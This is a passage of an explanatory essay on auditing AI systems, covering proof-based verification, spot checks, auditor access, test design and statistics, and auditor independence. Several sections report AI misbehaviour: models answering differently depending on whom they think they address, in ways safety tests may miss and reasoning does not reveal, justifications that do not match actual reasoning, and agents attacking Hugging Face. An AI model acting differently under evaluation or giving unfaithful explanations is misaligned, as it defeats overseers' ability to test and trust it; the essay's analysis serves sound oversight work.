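Another difficulty is that these systems produce proofs about a modified model. Ordinary AI arithmetic can give slightly different results from one run to the next, so Sable and FlashProve replace it with exact whole-number arithmetic. Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model picks the same next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. Song objects that the proof therefore covers the modified model while customers get the original. Solberg's answer is to give customers the modified model instead. It runs at a practical speed but scored 1.4 points lower than the original on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so a provider would have to offer a slightly worse product to be able to prove what customers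 were getting.

**Spot checks** need much less computation. In the method of Anchuri and colleagues, the provider first commits to every intermediate value in a calculation. The auditor then picks a random path from the output back to the input and recalculates only the steps along it. This cuts the provider's extra computing time from minutes to milliseconds, but the check is designed to catch only a substitute model that behaves very differently, and it reveals some of the model's internal values.

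In *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the auditor sends requests like any customer and demands proof only after the answer arrives, when it is too late for the provider to switch models. Normal service slows by 1% or less, although each audited request takes 400 to 900 times as long to check. If a provider cheats on a tenth of its requests and the check recognises only one cheated answer in a hundred, about 3,000 audited requests would still expose the provider with 95% probability.

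That calculation applies to a provider that cheats to save money and so has to cheat often. A lender that used a harsher model only for older applicants in one town would use it for far fewer than a tenth of requests, and random checks would probably miss it.

### The limits of explanations

Even with perfect proof that the approved model produced the 57, the applicant would not know why it did. If the bank used a chatbot instead of a scorer, it could ask the chatbot for an explanation, but Casper and colleagues cite evidence that language models' justifications tend not to match their actual reasoning. The chatbot might write "Refused because of a short employment history" even if the employment history had played no part.

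Many other explanation methods change the inputs and watch the output, as the examiner did with the applicant's age. Casper and colleagues warn that these methods often fail to identify what really caused a decision, and that a developer can design a system to produce innocent explanations for harmful decisions. In the loan example, if the applicant has worked for 40 years, changing only her age creates a 35-year-old who started work before birth, and the model may respond strangely to such an input. The 66 still proves that the software broke its two-point rule on this input, but it is weaker evidence that a real 35-year-old would have got the loan. The examiner could change the age to 55 as a more realistic check.

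An auditor with white-box access can look for the cause inside the model. If the model is a simple points table, the auditor can find the cause by reading the table. If it is a large neural network, the auditor might train a second, smaller program to guess applicants' ages from the network's activations. If the program does no better than chance, the network probably isn't using age, although a better program might still detect it. If the program succeeds, the auditor knows that the network contains information about age, but not whether that information affected the score. Casper and colleagues favour such methods but call them imperfect, and the thorough explanations of networks that they cite cover only simple tasks.

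The bank's safest answer is therefore to tell the applicant which model scored her, on what data and against what threshold, and which changes to the input would have reversed the result. It should be more careful about stating why the model refused her.

### Deep access and its risks

Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should get deeper access when the public needs more scrutiny. Later work mostly supports them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which attacks on a model's internals uncovered dangerous abilities that testing its inputs and outputs had missed entirely. Brundage and colleagues, who propose a scale of AI Assurance Levels, accept that high-stakes questions may require access to the internals.

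Developers have resisted giving inspectors access. In 2021 Google told the EU that there would "always be better methods" for checking an AI system than access to its source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated. But some of the objections are serious. Researchers have worked out details of a model's architecture from output probabilities alone. An evaluator who finds ways around a model's safeguards has a list that criminals could use, and someone who audits several companies may carry know-how between them. At the bank, the training data and logs contain the financial histories of people who never agreed to let an inspector read them.

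Casper and colleagues answer that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another. This is a good argument about know-how but a less convincing one about model weights, because a stolen copy can't be recalled and each additional person who holds a copy adds to the danger. The better compromises let auditors study a model without taking a copy.

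One option is a secure room on the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to examine nuclear facilities on site. Charnock and colleagues suggest further precautions from other industries, including escorts, accounts that expire automatically, a record of every file an auditor opens and a ban on wireless connections. Auditors can work freely in such a room, but they have to travel to it and the company controls who enters. According to Trask and colleagues, the evaluators who have so far received the weights of leading models tend to be people with close ties to the developer, such as its own employees.

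The other compromise is remote access. The auditor sends an analysis to the developer's servers, which run it on the real model and return only the results. Some results would let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so Casper and colleagues propose a procedure for ruling on requests that the developer disputes. Auditors can also write their code against a dummy model and made-up data before the developer runs it on the real ones. At the bank, an auditor could, without opening anyone's file, count how many borrowers over 60 had repaid their loans. Enclaves give both sides more protection, but Trask and colleagues found that the legal agreements and the review of each side's code now cause more delay than the computing does.

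Charnock and colleagues suggest matching the depth of access to the stakes, with black-box access for a minor update, grey-box access for a significant jump in ability, and white-box access when the decision to release a model depends on the result. Auditors also need enough time. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose what access they had, because finding no problems is much weaker evidence after a week of queries than after a month of access to the model's internals.

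## Designing tests whose results can be relied on

An auditor with good access can still run a bad test. The auditor has to decide what claim to test, how to measure it, which cases to try, what counts as a pass, how many trials to run and when to test again. A mistake in any of these can produce a number that looks precise but means very little. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), a request for comments from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

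### The claim

Testers could check even an exact claim, such as the loan scorer's two-point limit on the effect of age, in two ways. A scorer might add 20 points for half the older applicants and take 20 from the other half. It would pass if testers averaged the gap over all the pairs, because the average is zero, but it would fail on every pair if they checked each one separately.

The claim should also specify which system it covers. The bank's system includes the model, the feed that supplies credit reports, the threshold of 60 and the loan officers. If the feed sent monthly incomes but the model was built to use annual ones, the model could pass every test at the developer's offices and still refuse nearly every applicant at the bank.

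Few audits look for faults of this kind. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, searched 4,259 records for AI audits that examined how a system's parts work together or how the system fits its surroundings, and found 58. About two-thirds proposed a method rather than applying an existing one, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Many presented a model's accuracy as the performance of the whole system. One was presented as an audit of systems for diagnosing melanoma, a skin cancer, but measured only the models. The searches ended in late 2024, so the review leaves out later work.

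NIST has since drafted a method for building tests around an organisation's own objectives instead of using generic ones, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). This would suit the bank, which has its own feed and threshold, though tailored tests are harder to compare with those of other organisations.

### The measure

A measure is valid if it captures what the claim is about. The bank might want to know how often the software refuses people who would have repaid. It can't observe this directly, because it didn't lend to those people. It could instead count how often the software agrees with loan officers' past decisions. From 10,000 decisions, it might put the agreement at 94%, give or take half a point. But if the officers were too hard on older applicants, software that copied their bias would do well on this measure, and checking another 10,000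 decisions would only reduce the margin of error. A more valid test would be to lend to a random sample of applicants who scored below 60 and see who repays. The bank would lose money on some of these loans and might wait years for the answer.

Benchmarks, the standard sets of questions developers use to compare models, can have the same weakness. A benchmark that tests knowledge of discrimination law would give a chatbot a precise score without showing whether the chatbot discriminates.

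The testing software can also be wrong. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) looked for faults in their own audit of five widely used safety benchmarks, using two small open models. They edited the benchmark questions and recorded how the models' scores changed. Changing a question's format should make little difference to a model's answer, but changing its substance often should. They found five kinds of failure that readers could not have detected from the reported numbers.

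| Failure | What happened |
|---|---|
| Edits that changed nothing | On two benchmarks, the program put new answer labels in a field that the scoring code never read, so the model got the original question again |
| Misread answers | The program that picked answers out of one model's text recognised only 44% of them and marked the rest wrong |
| Scoring that broke the benchmark's rules | The code counted the more stereotyped of two sentences as correct, so a score of 0.99 looked like excellent fairness when the model had almost always preferred the stereotype |
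| Faulty margins of error | The code resampled the original and edited questions separately, although each edited question belongs with its original |
| A measure that didn't suit the benchmark | The measure rewarded models for changing their answers, but one benchmark swaps demographic groups to check that a fair model's answers stay the same |

The last failure made one result ambiguous. A model's answers did not change at all when the groups changed, which could mean that the benchmark was broken or that the model was perfectly fair. The model also chose the right answer from three options only 34% of the time, barely better than guessing, so the result is weak evidence for either explanation.

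Li and colleagues introduced one of the scoring faults themselves while repairing another, and noticed it only when they inspected the raw probabilities. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark could have passed all six checks they recommend, because two of the checks were still proposals. A study of two models can't establish how common such faults are elsewhere. Still, these were competent people looking for errors in their own work, and a regulator who received only the 0.99 would have had no reason to look for them.

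### The test cases

Made-up pairs of applications are good for isolating the effect of age. Real applications are better for estimating how often the bank makes mistakes, because they contain the mix of people who actually apply. But a random sample will include few people from small groups. If 2% of applicants are over 75, a sample of 5,000 will contain about 100 of them. Testers can deliberately include more people over 75 and then give each of them less weight in the overall figure. In New York City's audits of hiring software, missing data makes the problem of small groups worse.

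NIST's *New Report*, published in February 2026 to introduce its statistical guidance, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy, which is how well a system would do on the much larger population of similar questions. A chatbot that answers 170 of a benchmark's 200 questions correctly has a benchmark accuracy of 85%. The margin of error for its generalised accuracy is wider, because a different 200 questions might have been harder. Asking the same 200 questions ten times gives a better estimate of benchmark accuracy but doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from which questions were chosen. NIST warns that two models may differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population. A bank that picks the model with a slightly higher score may therefore be relying on a difference due to chance.

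Even the generalised figure applies only to questions like those in the benchmark, and results can also depend on who is asking. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara studied how three leading models' accuracy, truthfulness and refusals vary with a user's English, education and country of origin. If testers write every question in fluent English, they may never see the answers that some of the bank's customers get. Auditors of large platforms in the EU partly address this by creating simulated users. NIST's ARIA programme includes field tests with people, alongside model tests and attempts to make the system misbehave, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*.

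### The pass mark and the number of trials

Suppose the bank also runs a chatbot that must never reveal one customer's details to another. Testers hold 3,000 conversations with it and see no leaks. If the chatbot leaks in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance of *n* clean conversations in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the solution is roughly

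*p* = 3/*n*.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons reporting new procedures with no complications. It works for more than about 30 trials. For 3,000 clean conversations, the bound is one leak in 1,000, so the test can't rule out 1,000 leaks in a million conversations, though the true number may be far lower. To lower the bound to one leak in a million, the testers would need three million clean conversations.

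The rule no longer applies once a test finds a failure, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* lists this among the rule's shortcomings. With one leak in 3,000 conversations, a similar calculation gives a bound of about 4.7/*n*, or nearly 1,600 leaks per million conversations.

The pass mark has to cover cases where there is little evidence. Suppose the limit is one leak in 1,000 conversations. If the chatbot passes unless testers prove that it leaks more often, ten conversations without a leak are enough to pass, so the developer has an incentive to keep the test small. If it passes only when the 95% upper confidence bound on its leak rate is within the limit, it needs about 3,000 conversations without a leak, and a small test makes passing harder. The second rule seems better for serious harms because the developer can pay for more trials, but it also fails some good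 systems. A chatbot that leaks once in 10,000 conversations would still have about a 26% chance of leaking at least once in the 3,000 and failing.

Comparing two groups takes more cases than most people expect. A standard approximation for the number needed in each group is

*n* = 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²,

where *p* is the error rate and *d* is the difference that the test should be able to detect. The 16 is a rounded figure that gives the test 80% power, meaning that it detects a real difference of size *d* four times out of five. It also allows a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference.

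If the loan software wrongly refuses about 5% of people who would have repaid, and testers want to detect a one-point difference between older and younger applicants, they need 16 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² = 7,600 such people in each group. They need four times as many (30,400) to detect a half-point difference, but only about 300 to detect a five-point one. A small bank with 600 such applicants in each group could reliably detect only a gap of about 3.6 points or more, so a report of "no significant difference" from that bank would be weak evidence of equal treatment.

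The made-up pairs are much more efficient because the two applicants in each pair differ only in age. If the gap typically varies by ten points from pair to pair, 100 pairs give the average gap to within about two points, and a nine-point gap would be obvious. The other 4,900 pairs are still useful for finding unusual applicants whom the software treats much worse than average.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent and that testers recognise every failure. AI tests often break these assumptions. If testers make 3,000 conversations by rewording 30 questions, and the chatbot handles every version of a question in the same way, they have in effect run 30 trials and the bound is 10%. If reviewers spot only half the leaks, the bound doubles.

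The most damaging mistake is to test with cases that don't resemble real use. Suppose the testers asked only polite questions about mortgages. From their 3,000 conversations without a failure, they would learn almost nothing about what happens when a thief tries to trick the chatbot, and three million more polite questions would not help. A thief who finds one phrase that works can use it a thousand times. The same problem arises when a laboratory validates DNA-matching software on simpler samples than the one in a criminal case.

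An average can also hide how the errors are distributed. Researchers at Princeton University, who put 14 leading models through more than 500 benchmark runs, told NIST that evaluators should treat reliability as a separate objective from accuracy. One chatbot might always get the same 5% of questions wrong, while another gets each question wrong one time in 20. Both are 95% accurate. The bank could keep the first away from the topics it fails on, but the second could fail on any topic. Testers have to ask each question repeatedly to tell the two apart.

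### Reporting every run

A chatbot that leaks once in 1,000 conversations has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 without a leak. If its developer runs the whole test 14 times, there is about an even chance that at least one run is clean. The developer could then publish only that run, and every figure in the report would be true. The developer might not think of this as cheating, since it is easy to find some fault with the 13 failed runs.

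Critics can make the same mistake and find a difference where none exists. If software treats groups equally and someone makes 20 separate comparisons between them, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference.

The usual remedy is to write down the claim, the measure, the pass mark and the number of trials before testing, and then to report every run. Li and colleagues ask auditors to go further and publish a record of every fault they found in their own testing, including how it appeared in the results, how they fixed it and how much the headline figure changed. Outsiders would still find it hard to tell whether the record was complete. A developer can also test versions of the system privately before the official test, without outsiders knowing how many it tried.

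### When to test again

A test result covers only the version tested, so a system may need a new test after it changes. Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Davis and colleagues cite analyses that blame two main failures in how the parts of the system worked together: the aircraft's control software had changed and gone into service without adequate review, and the pilots lacked training in countering the errors. Aviation has required audits of such changes for decades, but AI has no requirement as strict.

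The bank should retest when the developer replaces the model or when a credit agency changes its reports. Raising the threshold from 60 to 65 doesn't change any scores, so nobody needs to rerun the 5,000 pairs, but the bank must recalculate how many people in each group it refuses. A retest may be due even if the software hasn't changed, because a recession can change who applies for loans and who repays them. Changes to the chatbot are harder to track, because if it runs on another company's model, the bank may not hear of an update unless the contract requires notice.

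Running the full test after every small change would be expensive, so the bank could run a short, fixed test each time and save the full test for major changes. If the short test finds no leaks in 500 conversations, the upper bound on the leak rate is six per 1,000 conversations, so the test can catch a serious fault but not a subtle one. It also becomes less informative with use, because developers who see the same 500 cases every week will tend to fix those cases first.

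### Systems tuned to the test

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, citing the violation notice, reports that the software detected a test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. These inputs closely followed the official test procedure, which was public.

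The official emissions test had a clear limit and any laboratory could repeat it, but its results for some Volkswagen diesels were a poor guide to how much they polluted on the road. Researchers at the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT) exposed this by driving three diesel cars on ordinary streets and highways. ICCT's *Ten Years After Dieselgate* puts the cost to Volkswagen at more than $34 billion.

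Other manufacturers' diesels also polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. For a long time, emissions from new diesel models rose while the legal limits fell, according to TU Dresden's *3 Lessons from the diesel emission scandal* (2025). An engineer can create this gap without test-detecting software by reducing an engine's emissions only at the speeds and temperatures the test uses.

AI developers can tune a model to a benchmark by training it on the questions, by accident or on purpose, or by adjusting it until the score goes up. A model may also pick up unintended clues about its situation. In August 2026, the non-profit lab Transluce reported that leading models answer differently depending on whom they think they are addressing. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave versions of Anthropic's Claude the same tasks under 280 user identities,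 including well-known AI researchers, celebrities and ordinary people. When the user was identified as a well-known AI researcher, Claude was less confident about its own behaviour, graded answers more harshly and reasoned at length more often.

The differences were small on average but larger for some individuals, especially researchers in AI safety. For example, Claude's stated confidence that it would act as it had just chosen to fell by an average of 1.4 percentage points. A narrower comparison found shifts in the same direction in most of 24 models from six families. Zhong and colleagues did not find the behaviour obviously harmful in the situations they tried, and it is very different from Volkswagen's fraud. They are concerned that many safety tests could miss behaviour that appears only with real and important people, because the tests use invented names and companies.

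Reading the models' reasoning does not reliably reveal the effect. Some older models often mentioned recognising the user, but the newest ones from OpenAI and Anthropic rarely do, even when their answers change.

### Making tests harder to game

Europe responded to the diesel scandal by changing its emissions test. Since September 2017, new car models have had to pass a road test as well as a laboratory test, and authorities also check cars already in use. *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that all of the roughly 90 cars the Centre tested under the new rules met the road limits for nitrogen oxides. Those limits were generous at first, at 2.1 times the laboratory limit, but most of the older diesels the Centre had tested emitted many times more.

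Manufacturers must also declare any software that switches off or reduces the emissions controls, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Manipulating vehicle emissions*. A duty like this would be harder to apply to AI, because a developer can't declare behaviour that it hasn't noticed. Volkswagen's engineers knew what they had written, but Zhong and colleagues think it unlikely that AI companies deliberately trained models to treat particular people differently.

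**Unannounced samples** come closest to the road test. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, says in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that testing environments "cannot be trusted alone" and that auditors need to sample a model's behavior without the model detecting it. At the bank, an auditor could draw conversations at random from the chatbot's records or pose as a customer. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling real conversations does not reveal new problems before they happen. It also can't inform the decision to release a model that nobody is using yet. Rare failures are as hard to find in real conversations as in staged ones, because 3,000 records without a failure put the same upper bound on the failure rate, one in 1,000, as 3,000 staged conversations would. Checking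 those records also requires the auditor to read customers' private messages.

**Held-back cases** make it harder to train on the test. The criterion can be public, as auditors generally want, while the particular applications or questions stay secret. In July 2026, NIST launched a voluntary programme that runs models on private data from outside contributors, and it plans to publish the scores. The programme began with three tests and results from one model. But outsiders can't check secret questions for errors, and the faults that Li and colleagues found in their own code suggest that such checks are needed. Developers also learn a little about the hidden cases each time they get a score, so whoever runs the test has to keep writing new ones. Keeping the questions secret also doesn't help if a model can recognise the kind of person asking them.

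**Monitoring after release** covers real users and continues as the system changes. Of these methods, only monitoring would show the bank how a recession had affected its loan scorer. But the company usually holds the records, and some harms never appear in them, such as refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, sets out the difficulties of monitoring. NIST's list of open questions includes how often to monitor and how monitoring relates to auditing.

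Monitoring also finds a fault only after the system has reached the public, and fixing it can take much longer. Ten years after the Volkswagen scandal, ICCT (2025) estimated that 16 million vehicles with suspected defeat devices were still on the road.

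## Choosing, paying and supervising the auditor

In most AI audits, the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who reports the loan scorer's nine-point age gap may lose next year's contract, while one known for leniency will find other clients. Even without a bribe, an auditor can favour the client by testing fewer cases or accepting a looser criterion. The company can also change auditors, as X did under the EU's rules for large platforms.

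The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that outside assessment can still reduce conflicts of interest compared with purely internal review. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade the auditor's independence from 0 to 3. A developer that reviews itself gets a 0, and a second team in the same reporting line gets a 1. A separate organisation that the audited company pays gets a 2, the grade they give most third-party audits of algorithms. An auditor gets a 3 only if someone other than the audited company appoints and pays it, and it has enforceable rights of access.

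Credit ratings offer some evidence that it matters who pays. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

### The Gujarat experiment

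Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly outside audit. Under the original system, each plant hired and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reported the readings to the state regulator. The rules required every audit team to have four members with relevant degrees and to be recertified every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

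Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment that began in 2009 and covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They left 240 plants under the old system and changed four things for the other 233, which they had picked at random:

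- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees ($900), whatever the readings were.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically ten days after the auditor's.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

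Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
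| Particle readings that auditors put just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that the colleges found in that range | 19% | 14% |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system, so the improvement did not come only from more honest firms joining the experiment.

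About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while air pollution showed no clear change. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases where its inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

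The finding on false reports is the stronger of the two. The average fall in pollution depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations. Each year, about 30% of the plants under the new system filed no audit. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but every auditor in the new system became eligible for it at once.

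### What the alternatives cost

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the Gujarat reform cost roughly $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on pollution equipment, and produced benefits of $7,300. They call these figures far from definitive. Most of the costs of AI audits can be described, but are harder to estimate in dollars.

| Arrangement | What it changes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
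| A regulator assigns the auditor | The company can't shop for a lenient one | Staff to run the allocation, and time for each auditor to learn an unfamiliar system |
| A common fund pays | The fee doesn't depend on the verdict | A levy or public money, and a fee high enough to cover the work (in Gujarat, nearly twice the market price) |
| Auditors rotate | No auditor can count on keeping a client | The departing auditor's knowledge of the system |
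| Someone re-checks the work | A false report may come to light | A second team with the same access (in Gujarat, for one reading in five) |
| Government inspectors do the audit | The inspector has no client to please | Public salaries, and competition with industry for the same experts |

Rotation looks weak by itself. Gujarat's old system already required it after three years, but the plant chose the next auditor, so auditors still benefited from a reputation for leniency. Duflo and colleagues argue that the other reforms also depend on one another. A plant can add a side payment to a generous official fee if nobody re-checks the readings, and a randomly assigned auditor will still skip the measurements if the fee doesn't cover them.

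Government inspectors avoid the commercial conflict of interest, but they can be too few or corrupt. Gujarat's regulator was responsible for about 20,000 plants, and the state's High Court introduced private audits because government inspections seemed to have failed.

### What carries over to AI

A company that picks its auditor has the same incentives whether it makes cloth or software, so a regulator could apply Gujarat's rules for assigning and paying auditors to audits of loan-scoring systems with few changes. The re-checks are harder to copy because they relied on an agreed way to measure each pollutant, so that two honest teams with the same equipment should get similar readings at the same outlet.

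Some AI tests can be repeated to check the auditor's result, including the one using 5,000 paired loan applications, as long as the developer keeps a copy of the audited model. A regulator could then pay auditors for accuracy, as in Gujarat. But if the criterion is vague, such as that a developer must "adequately manage catastrophic risk", there is no correct result to compare the auditor's finding with. A bonus for matching the re-checker would then reward auditors for guessing the re-checker's opinion.

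Random assignment also needs a supply of interchangeable auditors. In its first year, the Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms doing fairly standard work. Few organisations can assess the largest AI models, and each has its own specialities. An auditor may need months to understand a developer's systems, so yearly reassignment would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields such as financial auditing, where auditors also need time to get to know a client.

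The plants cleaned up because an accurate report could lead to their electricity being cut off. An AI developer that faces no penalty has less reason to act on even an honest audit.

### Inspecting the inspectors

Financial auditing lets companies choose their own auditors and relies on supervision of those auditors. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had approved the books of Enron, an energy company whose fraud came to light in 2001, and collapsed as a result. In 2002 Congress put the auditors of public companies under a non-profit board, the PCAOB, that decides who may do the work, inspects audits and fines offenders. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission also argued that companies should have to change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not require it.

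PCAOB staff reported in 2024 that in 46% of the audits they inspected in 2023, the auditor lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion, up from 40% in 2022. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and a deficient audit doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. Still, these failures occurred in a profession with detailed standards, long experience and two decades of inspections. AI auditors mostly have none of these, and without inspections nobody would know how often their opinions lack sufficient evidence.

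*AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) proposes a similar structure for AI, with compulsory audits by professionals who follow set standards under government oversight. This would be easier to introduce than the Gujarat system because companies could keep hiring their own auditors. But it would leave the original conflict of interest in place and rely on inspectors to catch the bad audits that result.

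### Certifying competence

ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify AI management systems, including rules on impartiality. A management system is the set of policies and responsibilities through which an organisation handles its AI, and a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42001, specifies its contents. The certificate therefore covers the organisation's procedures and does not guarantee how any particular AI system behaves.

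US states have begun to regulate the auditors themselves. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from an advocacy group whose staff testified for California's bills, describes three measures enacted in 2026:

| Law | What it does |
|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | Creates a state registry of AI auditors and bars unregistered people and companies from offering or conducting AI audits |
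| California SB 813 | Tells the Government Operations Agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations |
| Virginia HB 797 | Tells a legislative commission to study the licensing of such organisations and recommend a law, which legislators could consider in early 2027 |

California's registry will show who is working as an auditor, but it can't show much about their skill until there are standards to judge it by. The ban on unregistered auditors probably doesn't apply to journalists and academics who test AI systems from outside, since the statutes cover only audits of a company's arrangements for complying with state law.

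Credentials help keep out people who can't do the work, but they do less to ensure that qualified people do it honestly when they have a reason not to. Gujarat's auditors had the right degrees and certificates, yet 29% of their readings were falsely reported as within the limit.

Qualified auditors are scarce. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because a role with no counterpart "can't be audited". These experts can earn far more elsewhere. Demand for them will rise as Illinois's audit duty takes effect.

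Audit firms may fill the gap with AI agents, which raises a new question about independence. If the auditor's agent runs on the same model as the system under audit, both may miss the same faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a formula from survey sampling to show how little extra agents then add. If *n* auditors make errors with correlation *ρ*, together they are worth

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent auditors. With a correlation of 0.5, ten agents are worth about 1.8 auditors, and no number of agents is worth more than two. Different brands of model may not help as much as one would hope, because Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a test in which nine AI judges from seven model families carried roughly two independent votes. A human who repeats the most important checks shares none of the model's components, although some faults are hard for everyone to spot.

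### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic would do so at once. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Anthropic already published risk reports hundreds of pages long, but Amodei wrote that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

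By October, Anthropic had given desks and equipment in its offices to six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Both companies had joined a White House accord on the subject.

Critics doubt that people can stay impartial in this position. Chiodo described auditors who get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks and almost become friends with the staff. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) adds that METR has disclosed strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some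 of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if the rules for accountants applied to it.

Gyges also rejects Amodei's comparison with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, because a bank can't remove them, while Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) has since partly addressed this objection by including embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. A law could give evaluators rights that a company cannot withdraw.

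The main argument for embedding evaluators is that outsiders otherwise arrive too late and see too little. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. A dangerous model could do harm earlier, while the company was using it internally. Apollo gives the example of OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, much earlier in development than a final test would take place. Many risks also depend on whether the company monitors every use of a model and how staff respond to warnings, which a test of the model can't reveal. Apollo has an interest in making this argument because it is becoming an embedded evaluator itself, but these are sound reasons for giving evaluators access during development.

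They are weaker reasons for a permanent desk. Chiodo, one of the sharpest critics of embedding, also says that auditors need access to people above all, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none. An auditor could get that access by interviewing engineers on regular visits. Rotating auditors through short postings would be another compromise, though some accumulated knowledge would be lost.

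### What METR could publish

METR's first assessments under its deeper access show both the value of the arrangement and the problems with redaction. From August to October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

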